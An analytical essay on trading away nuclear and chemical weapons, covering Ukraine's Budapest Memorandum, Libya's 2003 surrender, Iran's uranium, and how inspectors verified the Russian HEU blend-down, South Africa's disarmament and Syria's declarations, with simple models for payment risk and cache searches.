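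A more acceptable sequence might begin with Natanz and Fordow, whose locations are already public, in return for limited access to frozen funds. Iran could disclose where the uranium is only after a ceasefire had held for an agreed period. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has also urged gradual steps towards restoring inspections. This sequence would leave the payer uncertain for longer about the material it cares about most, so it should withhold the larger benefits until Iran discloses the uranium's location.

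Neither government was close to accepting such a sequence in early December. Iranian officials ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war ended and refused to discuss sending the highly enriched uranium abroad, according to The Times of Israel's *'Break the blockade'*. They were threatening to break the American blockade by force. On 1 December, Trump said that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Qatar said the same day that all the parties were still in contact.

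## Keeping the payer's promises after the surrender

Even in a well-ordered exchange, the holder may have nothing left to hand over while the payer still owes something. A state can't reassemble bombers it has cut up, but the payer can quickly stop a shipment or renege on a promise. Spaniel's model suggests that the payer also has less reason to keep paying at that point.

The risk that a new government will end the benefits hardly matters for cash or fuel that has already arrived, but it matters a great deal for benefits spread over many years. Suppose a holder gets market access worth 10 units a year, starting now, and values each year's units at 90 percent of the previous year's. If the access lasts forever, it is worth 100 units today. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new government ends it for good, it is worth only about 53.

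Security assurances are even harder to value, because the holder can't find out whether the promised protection will work until someone attacks. The payer can't deliver a small part of it first as a test. If the protection fails, the holder may be fighting for survival and unable to rebuild what it gave up.

### What Ukraine had

*The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) is a detailed account of Ukraine's disarmament by a former American diplomat who worked on it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and some 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil, more warheads than Britain, France and China combined. It also had about 2,500 tactical warheads, meant for shorter-range use.

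Ukraine could guard these weapons but probably couldn't fire them on its own. Officials in both capitals said launching a missile required orders from the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and from the Ukrainian president. American officials thought Ukraine might be able to gain sole control. In late 1993 they learned that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads, although Russia had removed the firing devices from them.

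The tactical warheads left Ukraine first, by May 1992, before anyone had agreed to pay for them. When Ukraine later asked for compensation for the uranium inside, Russia refused. Ukraine eventually got it because it still had the strategic warheads and wouldn't sign a deal on those until Russia agreed to pay for both.

### The bargain of 1994

The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia for dismantling and receive reactor fuel in return. In the first ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would transfer at least 200 warheads. At the prices in the American uranium contract, that much uranium was worth about $78 million before the cost of making it into rods. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get started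 and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.

Ukrainian monitors would also watch Russia dismantle the warheads, so Ukraine could check what happened to its weapons after they left. Pifer reports that the Russian military considered this nearly unprecedented.

The presidents put two promises in private letters. Ukraine committed to a final date of 1 June 1996, which its government didn't want parliament to see. Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads, but feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. The two countries later settled on writing off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's debt.

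Security was the hardest issue to negotiate. Ukraine proposed a treaty with security guarantees in July 1993, and American officials strongly objected. They didn't want to take a treaty to the Senate, and they avoided the word "guarantee" because it suggested a commitment like the one NATO members have. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word meant only "assurance". The other two delegations confirmed this, so Ukraine's negotiators knew that no one was promising to fight for Ukraine.

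### The six commitments

The leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. In its text, the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States commit themselves to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from threatening or using force against its territory or political independence, and never use weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows;
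3. refrain from economic coercion that would subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
5. not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
6. consult, along with Ukraine, if a question arises about these commitments.

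The first five items "reaffirm" promises the three states had already made elsewhere. None of the six obliges anyone to defend Ukraine. The fourth relies on the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and the sixth requires the states only to consult. France and China gave separate assurances of their own.

### What Ukraine received

| Promise | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel for the strategic warheads | Russia | Arrived alongside the warhead transfers, with minor delays |
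| Debt relief for the tactical warheads | Russia | Settled after a dispute in May 1996 that nearly stopped the last transfers |
| Help with destroying missiles, silos and bombers | United States | Delivered; Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001 |
| Respect for borders, and no use of force | Russia, Britain, United States | Russia broke both in 2014 and again in 2022 |
| Consultations | All four signatories | Russia refused to attend when Ukraine called them over Crimea |

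Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and fought in the eastern Donbas region, then launched a full invasion in 2022. The detail about the consultations comes from Cruise (2026), in *The Budapest Memorandum*. Russia denies having broken the memorandum. According to OBOZ.UA's *Клинтон вспомнил о Будапештском меморандуме* (2026), Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov claimed in 2025 that the document was about not using nuclear weapons against states that don't have them. His account describes the fifth commitment but leaves out the first two.

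Ukraine received most of the fuel, debt relief and dismantling help while it still had warheads to withhold. If the fuel deliveries had stopped, Ukraine could have stopped the trains carrying the warheads away. The last two trains left on 31 May 1996, and after that Ukraine had no comparable way to enforce the promise about its borders. The promise still held for almost eighteen years, so the surrender doesn't explain the invasions by itself.

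Britain and the United States kept to the text of the Budapest Memorandum. Pifer argues in CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024) that American officials had told the Ukrainians the United States would act if Russia broke its word, but wouldn't send troops. Nobody discussed what the action would be. By late 2024 the United States had provided well over $100 billion in military and financial aid over three years, far more than the memorandum required. But Ukraine couldn't have counted on this aid in 1994, and couldn't have claimed it if Congress had refused.

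### Whether Ukraine could have kept a usable arsenal

One argument against Ukraine keeping its nuclear weapons is that they would have been hard to maintain. Soviet warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years, and many of the warheads and missiles would have reached the end of theirs by the late 1990s. Most of the plants that built and maintained the warheads were in Russia. Ukraine had no test site and did not produce tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. Shortly after independence, Ukrainian officials spent a day reviewing these problems with senior rocket officers and concluded that keeping a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing.

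Pifer thinks that if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons, it would have lost Western aid and cheap international loans, and that Russia might have gone to war in the 1990s to disarm it. A Russian first strike could have destroyed most of the weapons in Ukraine, but Ukraine couldn't have destroyed most of Russia's.

Ukraine was, however, unusually well placed to try to keep the weapons. A Ukrainian factory had built the 46 most modern missiles, the SS-24s, which could have stayed in service longer than the rest. Ukraine had the expertise to maintain a missile force, and its soldiers already had custody of the warheads. Some officials in the first Bush administration saw value in a Ukrainian deterrent against a resurgent Russia. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way for Ukraine to deter Russia, since no other state would give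 it a meaningful guarantee.

Mearsheimer seems to have been right about the guarantee, but that doesn't mean Ukraine could have built and paid for its own nuclear deterrent. It had no usable deterrent in 1994, though it could probably have produced a small working force after several dangerous years if Russia had let it. Its warheads were also losing value every year, so waiting for a better offer was risky.

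It is more useful for a designer to ask whether Ukraine could have traded the weapons for better protection. Pifer believes that Ukrainian officials would have demanded firmer guarantees if they had foreseen the invasions, but that the United States and Britain would have refused. More money for conventional defence might have been easier to get, and a later government couldn't have taken it back.

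### Libya's surrender

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had negotiated secretly with the United States and Britain for nine months. The talks began around the time of the invasion of Iraq, and that October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. But Libya had wanted to escape sanctions since the 1990s, so fear only partly explains its decision.

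According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi said in July 2009 that Libya had been close to making a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had found that the programme was at a much earlier stage, and Qaddafi had an obvious reason to exaggerate what he had given up.

The Moscow Times' *Memos Reveal US Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (2010) describes how the United States, Russia and others removed centrifuges, uranium and other nuclear equipment from Libya. According to the IAEA, in March 2004 Russia took back fresh reactor fuel containing about 13 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly half the agency's threshold for a bomb. Libya also eliminated its Scud-C missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that Libya won permission to keep its shorter-range Scud-Bs until September 2009, and that it accepted annual checks on them on condition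 that it could buy Russian replacements. Libya had still not finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2011.

Libya received much of the economic and diplomatic benefit. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. American oil companies also returned to the country.

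### The uranium that stayed on the runway

Libya's last highly enriched uranium, 5.2 kilograms in used reactor fuel, was due to leave for Russia in November 2009. On 20 November, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Libya ordered the American and Russian teams to stop preparing it, despite signed agreements, and the Russian plane returned empty.

There was so little uranium that it posed almost no risk of a Libyan bomb. Libya's leverage came from the seven casks holding it. The embassy warned that the heat could crack the casks and release radioactive material unless someone unloaded them within three months. The Moscow Times reports that American experts had seen only one armed guard at the site.

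Libya's reason for stopping the shipment is less clear than most retellings suggest. Another cable, also on Scoop, describes the Libyans as seeking a renewed American commitment in return for the shipment. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the ambassador he would "fix" the problem once Washington conveyed that commitment. This fits the usual story, in which Libya felt it hadn't received its full reward. But The New York Review of Books attributes the delay to Qaddafi's anger that two of his personal requests had been refused, and Libyan officials at the site gave no reason. Saif al-Islam may have been presenting his father's anger as a negotiating position.

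The casks left on 21 December. In the embassy's view, the flight completed Libya's nuclear commitments. It also removed the last nuclear item that Libya could hold back if the payer disappointed it.

Fifteen months later, Western aircraft were bombing Qaddafi's forces. He had used violence against an uprising, and the UN Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians in March 2011. NATO's campaign helped the rebels win, and they killed him that October.

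Neither the United States nor Britain had publicly promised to keep Qaddafi in power or to stand aside if he attacked his own people. Libya is therefore a different failure from Ukraine, where a signatory broke its promise. Still, other leaders can reasonably doubt that NATO would have bombed a Libya with nuclear weapons. A holder that mainly fears being overthrown will notice that the 2003 deal did not address that fear.

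### What North Korea and Iran say they learned

In March 2011, within days of the first strikes, a North Korean Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Libya had been tricked into disarming so that it could be invaded. The same month, Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West.

These statements are weak evidence about what caused either country's policy. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate can't explain why it built them. Whatever they believed, both governments also had reasons to tell this story: to justify an expensive programme to their own people and to signal to a future payer that it would have to offer more.

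Iran's later behaviour is better evidence because it meant giving something up. Four years after Khamenei's speech, Iran agreed to ship out most of its enriched uranium, which it wouldn't have done if it had concluded that a country should never surrender anything. But it insisted on keeping its centrifuges, which suggests a narrower lesson, that a holder should keep some way of starting again, though Iran had wanted to keep enriching long before 2011.

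UNN's *Why the Budapest Memorandum became a bitter lesson in Ukraine's history* reports that, on the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, Ukraine's Foreign Ministry asked what arguments anyone could now offer to states considering nuclear weapons. Ukraine's government has an interest in drawing a broad lesson because it wants more support, but the point is fair. Even if the Ukrainian and Libyan cases didn't cause anyone to build a bomb, they make it easier for officials who oppose a deal to win the argument at home. In the acceptance test, they lower p, the holder's estimate of the chance of being paid.

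### Paying up front

The simplest remedy is to deliver the benefit while the holder still has leverage. The Ukrainian fuel schedule shows that this works for goods. But early delivery puts more of the risk on the payer, and it does little for a promise of protection, which the payer can only keep in the future.

A payer can deliver part of that promise early, through measures such as air defences, training and fortifications, which stay with the holder even if the payer loses interest. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, now calls a strong army and defence industry one of the guarantees his country needs, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Виправити помилки Будапештського меморандуму* (2026). Offering this kind of military aid in exchange for a surrender is closer to a proposal than a tested method. It also wouldn't suit every holder. Few governments would have wanted to arm Qaddafi,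 and the weapons could have frightened his neighbours.

### Putting assets out of the payer's reach

A payer could deposit money abroad and forfeit it for breaking a promise. This works only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it exceeds what the payer would gain by cheating. If cheating is worth 50 and the custodian has an even chance of enforcing the terms, the deposit has to be more than 100.

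Escrow has been used for ordinary payments, including the Iranian money in Qatar that Washington blocked. Nobody seems to have posted a large deposit that they would forfeit by invading another country. The closest case came in 2022, when Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. The reserves hadn't deterred the invasion, but Russia had never pledged them and may not have expected to lose access to so much. An explicit deposit would at least make the penalty clear beforehand, though a great power confident enough to invade would probably refuse to post one.

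### Treaties and political statements

A treaty ratified by the Senate is politically harder for a new American president to abandon than a political statement, partly because more people have committed themselves to it. Ratification would have been useful for the 2015 Iran deal, which one president made and the next left. But it is far from complete protection, since the United States withdrew from the ratified Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

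Ratification does even less against a state that is willing to break the law. Russia and Ukraine ratified a friendship treaty in the late 1990s that recognised their border, and Russia violated it along with the memorandum. Ukraine treated the memorandum as a treaty and registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, after losing Crimea. Registering it may have helped Ukraine's legal case, but Russia kept Crimea.

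Soldatenko (2025), in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, argued that ceasefire negotiations should give Ukraine the security guarantees it didn't get in 1994. Sybiha likewise demands legally binding guarantees. Binding language is worth having, but a designer should care more about what a guarantor has to do, by when, and with which forces, because a binding treaty could still require its members only to consult.

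Publicity may help too, because a government can break a promise more easily when few voters have heard of it. Mariana Budjeryn, who has written a history of Ukraine's disarmament, notes in EPIK's *Promises undelivered* (2026) that hardly anyone outside Ukraine and the negotiations noticed the signing in Budapest.

### More guarantors

Suppose each of three guarantors has a 30 percent chance of coming to the holder's aid. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they all decide for the same reason, and so act or stay out together, the chance is only 30 percent. Ukraine's situation was closer to the second case, because Britain and the United States both feared a direct war with a nuclear-armed Russia.

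Ukraine had assurances from all five permanent members of the Security Council and was still invaded, so getting assurances from more states isn't enough. One of the five, Russia, was also the most likely attacker. A promise from a likely attacker is only a promise of restraint, and the holder still needs someone else to respond if the attacker breaks it.

Alliances with troops on the ground have a better record. South Korea gave up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under heavy American pressure, and American forces have stayed there since. An attacker would have to fight them from the first day, which makes the American promise to defend South Korea much easier to believe. But the United States had its own reasons to defend South Korea. It would be far less willing to station troops in a country just because that country had surrendered uranium.

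Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* goes a little too far in concluding that governments should stop using security assurances to prevent proliferation. Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances as Ukraine on the same day, and a written promise can still be a useful addition to money and normal relations. It is a mistake, though, to make that promise a large share of what the payer offers.

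### Keeping a legal capability

The last remedy leaves the holder with something lawful that it could use to start again, such as a monitored enrichment plant. This remedy is the closest to Spaniel's model, in which the ability to build keeps the payments coming. The 2015 deal with Iran tested it. When the United States left the deal, Iran could respond by enriching more with its remaining centrifuges, which gave it bargaining power that Libya no longer had.

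Iran's retained enrichment capability didn't bring the sanctions relief back, and it gave Israel and the United States a target to bomb in 2025. A retained capability is useful for threatening a payer that still wants a deal, but it may make the holder less safe against one that would rather attack. It also means that the holder gives up less, and that someone has to keep inspecting the plant for as long as it runs.

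## Verifying the surrender of weapons and materials

The payer also has reasons to distrust the holder, which can hand over less than it promised, substitute something less dangerous, or keep a secret second stock. Inspectors guard against this with steps that follow a fairly standard order.

| Step | What the inspector does | How a holder could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Reads the holder's account of what it has and where | Leave something out |
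| Measurement | Weighs and tests the declared items | Substitute other material, or exploit errors in the instruments |
| Sealing | Puts tags and seals on what it has measured | Break a seal and swap the contents between visits |
| Removal or destruction | Watches the material leave or become useless | Divert some of it on the way |
| Search | Looks for things that the holder didn't declare | Hide them well, or keep moving them |
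| Later monitoring | Returns to check that nothing has restarted | Wait until the visits stop |

Measurement, sealing and destruction show whether a declaration is correct but reveal little about whether it is complete. A holder that wants to cheat will probably find it easier to hide a cache than to falsify agreed measurements.

### Following Russian uranium from the warhead to the pipe

US monitoring of its purchase of 500 tons of Russian weapons uranium is an unusually well-documented check on correctness. In *Transparency*, Benton, Decman and Leich (2005) list three things the United States wanted to establish: that the highly enriched uranium (HEU) came from weapons, that the plants turned the same HEU into oxide, and that they blended the declared amount into low-enriched uranium (LEU).

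Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how sealed containers of weapon parts arrived at two plants, in Seversk and Ozersk. The American monitors couldn't open them because the shapes of the parts were secret. But uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, and the rate of those rays showed whether the uranium inside was weapons-grade.

Plant workers cut the parts into shavings, which the monitors measured again, and burned the shavings to make oxide. The monitors put American tags and seals on the oxide canisters before the canisters left for other plants. There, workers converted the oxide to gas and blended it with uranium at 1.5 percent uranium-235. The Americans took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable detectors.

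According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), about a third of the fuel that Russia delivered from 1995 to 1998 left before monitoring rules covered it. American officials had accepted this to get some of the uranium blended and out of Russia while the two sides worked out the details. That was a reasonable risk when theft from Russian stores was a serious worry, but nobody could observe that blending afterwards.

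The first monitors arrived in February 1996. In October Russia agreed to stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. By February 1998 it had carried out 95 percent of them, according to the U.S. Energy Department. The United States got better inspections at little cost, because the advance was only early payment for fuel it was already buying.

The monitors could visit each plant up to six times a year, for up to five days at a time, and had to give 30 working days' notice, which left the plant about six weeks to prepare. At one blending plant, in Novouralsk, the Americans had a permanent office from August 1996 and could go in daily, but they could request samples from the blending point only four times a year. By October 1998 Russian technicians had taken and analysed eleven samples while the monitors watched, which showed only that weapons-grade uranium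 was going into the mixture at those eleven moments in 32 months.

In 1997 the monitors found a cylinder of fuel that didn't meet the agreement's requirements, and the United States refused to accept it as part of the deal. The American buyer later paid for it under a separate contract. The cylinder was one of about a thousand, judging by the weight of the fuel delivered through 1998. Because the fuel was paid for by delivery, the United States could reject one cylinder without calling off the purchase.

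### The three pipes

From 1999 the Americans also had instruments that continuously measured enrichment and flow in the three pipes that met at a blending point. One pipe brought in HEU gas, one brought in the diluting uranium, and one carried away the LEU. The instruments took their measurements from outside the pipes, so they didn't interrupt production.

To measure enrichment, a detector counted the gamma rays from uranium-235. A high count could mean more highly enriched uranium or just more gas, so a second radioactive source sent gamma rays through the pipe. The share that got through showed how dense the gas was.

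*Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 1999) explains how the flow meter worked. A source beside the pipe sent neutrons into the gas, where they split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The gas carried the fragments downstream, where a detector picked up the gamma rays they gave off. A shutter in front of the source opened and closed every few seconds, so the fragments arrived in pulses.

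If the detector is 3 metres downstream and a pulse takes 6 seconds to reach it, the gas is moving at half a metre a second. The strength of the pulse shows how much uranium-235 is in each metre of pipe. If that is 2 grams, uranium-235 is flowing at 1 gram a second.

The shutter also let the monitors follow the HEU into the finished fuel. The shutter on the HEU pipe operated for ten minutes and then stayed closed for ten. If detectors on the outgoing pipe picked up the same 20-minute cycle, uranium from the HEU pipe was ending up in the product. A plant that diverted its HEU and sent ordinary LEU down the outgoing pipe would have had to fake that cycle.

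The first set of instruments, at Novouralsk, was two years late. Russia had to license the equipment and worried about how the United States would use the data. The other two blending plants got theirs in 2003 and 2004, so the instruments did not cover all the blending until 2004. By then Russia had diluted nearly half of the 500 tons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (2010) notes that the systems were housed in enclosures designed to reveal tampering and kept recording when no monitors were present.

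The Energy Department spent about $44 million on monitoring from 1994 to 1998, around 5 percent of the $940 million that Russia had received for the fuel by April 1999.

The agreement gave the Americans no access to the plants where Russia dismantled its warheads, and the instruments on the pipes couldn't show whether HEU had ever been in a weapon. The sealed containers of weapon parts were good evidence that it had, but the monitors couldn't link a container to a particular warhead. This hardly mattered for removing bomb material, because HEU from a storeroom is as dangerous as HEU from a warhead, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement that paid for each warhead dismantled.

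### Russian checks in the United States

Russia wanted to know that the United States wasn't enriching the fuel again for weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Implementing HEU Transparency Measures* describes a Russian office at the Portsmouth, Ohio, plant where the fuel arrived. Russian monitors could also read the documents that tracked the fuel and visit the American factories that made it into fuel rods. In October 2005, for example, seven monitors spent two weeks at a plant in Kentucky and two fuel factories. They had no right to visit the power stations.

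The inspectors in the United States probably had little to find, since the country no longer needed new HEU for weapons. But their visits meant that both countries accepted inspectors, which must have made the arrangement easier to defend in Moscow.

### What measurement can miss

A 1 percent error on 500 tons is 5 tons. At 90 percent enrichment, that contains 4.5 tons of uranium-235, or 180 times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. (The Energy Department's figure of 20,000 bombs for the whole purchase implies 200. It seems to count 25 kilograms of HEU per bomb, whereas the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 inside.)

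The effect of measurement error on the total depends on whether the error is random or consistent. Suppose inspectors measure the 500 tons in 500 batches of one ton. If each reading is off by about 1 percent at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.2 tons. If the instrument always reads 1 percent high, the total is off by the full 5 tons. The laboratories calibrated their detectors against uranium samples of known enrichment to guard against this consistent error.

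The flow meters' specification allowed an error of 20 percent either way, which is 6 tons on 30 tons of highly enriched uranium (HEU) a year. The meters were useful for showing that blending was taking place, but much less useful for showing how much HEU went in.

A better estimate comes from the finished fuel, which the buyer could check after delivery. If P is the weight of the fuel, and p, h and b are the enrichments of the fuel, the HEU and the diluting uranium, then the weight of HEU that went in is

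H = P × (p − b) / (h − b)

With Timbie's figures of 915 tons of fuel at 4.4 percent, HEU at 90 percent and diluting uranium at 1.5 percent, H is 30.0 tons. If the diluting uranium was really at 1.6 percent, H is only 29.0 tons. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the diluting uranium's enrichment would therefore hide the absence of a ton of weapons-grade uranium every year, which is a good reason to measure all three pipes.

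The United States could accept such errors because Russia was going to keep hundreds of tons of HEU anyway. They would be intolerable if a holder of 500 tons had agreed to give up all of it. They hardly matter for a small stock, since one percent of 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains 2.6 kilograms of uranium-235, about a tenth of what a bomb needs. With a small holder, a hidden second store is a greater concern for the payer than measurement error.

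### Diluting on site or shipping out

| | Dilution on site | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on blending equipment and the supply of diluting uranium | Depends on packing, transport and a country willing to take it |
| Reversal | The holder can enrich the diluted uranium again | The holder has to make or acquire new material |
| Proof | Inspectors watch the blending, then keep checking the product | Inspectors measure the material before it leaves, and the recipient can measure it again |
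| Main risk | The stock stays within the holder's reach | Theft or accident on the way, or a custodian that the holder doesn't trust |

Diluting 440 kilograms of uranium, the size of Iran's unverified stock, from 60 percent to 4.4 percent enrichment takes about 6.6 tons of natural uranium. At the pace of Russia's three blending plants, this would take less than a week, but few other countries have similar plants. A small stock can be removed quickly, as in Venezuela, where the operation took six weeks.

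Removal is also harder to reverse. In the earlier example of a small hidden plant, shipping out all the enriched uranium put a bomb 11 years away, compared with 2.6 years after dilution. Removal also protects the material from whatever happens in the country later. NTI's *Risky Business* points out that weapons-usable uranium could have been caught in the fighting in Ukraine if it hadn't left the country more than a decade ago.

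Removal allows better verification of the material that leaves than dilution does, because the recipient can test it in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. Neither method proves anything about material the holder never presented. A holder that refuses removal out of pride or distrust may still accept dilution. The best compromise is then probably the Russian one, where the holder dilutes the uranium at home and exports the result.

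### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa's case tested whether inspectors could establish afterwards how much nuclear material a country had made. The country had built six nuclear weapons and started a seventh, secretly dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The agency's member states asked it to check whether the list was complete. At the time, South Africa hadn't admitted to the weapons, which President F. W. de Klerk disclosed in March 1993.

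Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, IAEA officials, described the work in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995). The inspectors used old operating records to calculate how much HEU the country could have produced, then compared the result with the list. The principle is simple bookkeeping, since all the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to end up somewhere:

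uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

At first, the calculations for South Africa's two enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies in uranium-235, which left open the possibility that the country had made more enriched uranium than it declared.

An innocent explanation was plausible, because plants measure waste less carefully than weapons material. If a plant's 300 tons of waste has an average enrichment of 0.30 percent but the records give 0.31 percent, the records overstate the uranium-235 in the waste by 30 kilograms, which is more than enough for a bomb. An unwanted chemical reaction in 1979 had also shut down the South African pilot plant for about two years, which made its history harder to reconstruct.

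South Africa gave the inspectors more records, let them take more measurements and made former staff available. In 1993 the agency concluded that the amount of HEU the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. After de Klerk's announcement, weapons specialists joined the team. They checked the accounts of the dismantled weapons, visited the workshops and watched South Africa make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

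A finding of "consistent" is weaker than one of "complete", because if the waste alone is uncertain by 30 kilograms, no calculation can rule out that 25 kilograms are missing. South Africa's government had also destroyed the weapon designs and dismantled the weapons before any inspector arrived, so the team never saw a finished bomb. The conclusion rested partly on the government's behaviour, particularly its willingness to answer follow-up questions and open places that weren't on the list.

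Like South Africa's, North Korea's first account contained discrepancies. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium only once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused access to two sites that might have explained the difference. Treating any discrepancy as proof of cheating would have wronged South Africa, and the way each country responded to the discrepancy was much better evidence of whether it was cheating than the discrepancy itself.

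### Syria's declaration and what it left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Because the country was at war, ships took the chemicals away to be destroyed elsewhere. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified that all the chemicals removed in 2014 were destroyed, along with all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

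The operation succeeded in verifying what Syria had declared, but it did not establish that the declaration was complete. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The clearest evidence that something was missing was the use of chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council demanded that Syria declare where it had made and stored those weapons.

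Inspectors made little headway until the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new authorities had some reason to expose their predecessors' secrets and none to protect them. The OPCW had information that over 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in chemical weapons work. By January 2026, its teams had visited 19 locations, only four of them previously declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

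The teams' early finds were modest. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site the OPCW already knew about, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026, worsening security forced the inspectors out of the country for several weeks.

In May, a team visiting undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW reported that month that it still could not call Syria's declaration accurate and complete, so Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) was premature in describing the find as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons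 means for Syria* (2026) warned that more weapons could be buried or vulnerable to theft.

In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and the hidden munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014.

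The search was still uncovering items in the autumn. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition. The newspaper's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told a conference in The Hague on 24 November that there had been "important progress". Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that Syria also announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, under OPCW verification. At the conference, Syria asked for a joint timetable for finishing the work, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

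The original deal still looks worthwhile because it removed 1,300 tons of chemicals from a civil war in which the government could have used them and armed groups could have stolen them. But if the full benefit had been released when the last declared chemicals left, a cheating government would have received all of it. The hidden weapons came to light through a change of government, which the designers of a deal cannot arrange in advance.

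### How many sites to search

Inspectors who have no idea where to look can pick sites at random and calculate their odds of finding a hidden cache. Suppose a holder has hidden caches at two of 100 possible sites. If inspectors visit 30 sites, the chance of missing both caches is (70/100) × (69/99), or about 0.49, so the chance of finding at least one is about 0.51.

| Sites visited out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one cache | Chance of finding both |
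|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Which column matters depends on the purpose of the visits. Seventy visits are very effective if finding one cache is enough to expose the holder and trigger a penalty, but the odds of success are slightly worse than even if the aim is to remove everything.

These odds hold only if inspectors always notice a cache when they visit its site. If they notice it only 80 percent of the time, the probability of finding at least one cache is 0.81 with 70 visits and 0.42 with 30. The odds also hold only if the holder does not move the caches, which is doubtful if the holder gets weeks of notice.

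Information improves the odds of finding a hidden cache much faster than extra visits do. If a defector's evidence narrows the possible sites to 40, then 30 visits have a 0.94 probability of finding at least one cache, which is higher than for 70 visits at random. The OPCW used this approach in Syria, interviewing former weapons experts, reading the old government's documents and visiting high-priority sites first. A payer should therefore ask for records and interviews as well as a quota of inspections. It can also pay more for them, since a holder that opens its archives helps inspectors detect anything it has kept back.

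### What deters cheating

A holder that weighs the risks will keep the bargain only if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that inspectors catch it, F is the penalty if they do, and G is the gain from cheating. F includes losing the hidden material. If G is 50 and inspectors visit 30 of the 100 sites, F has to be more than about 98. If they visit 70, about 55 is enough.

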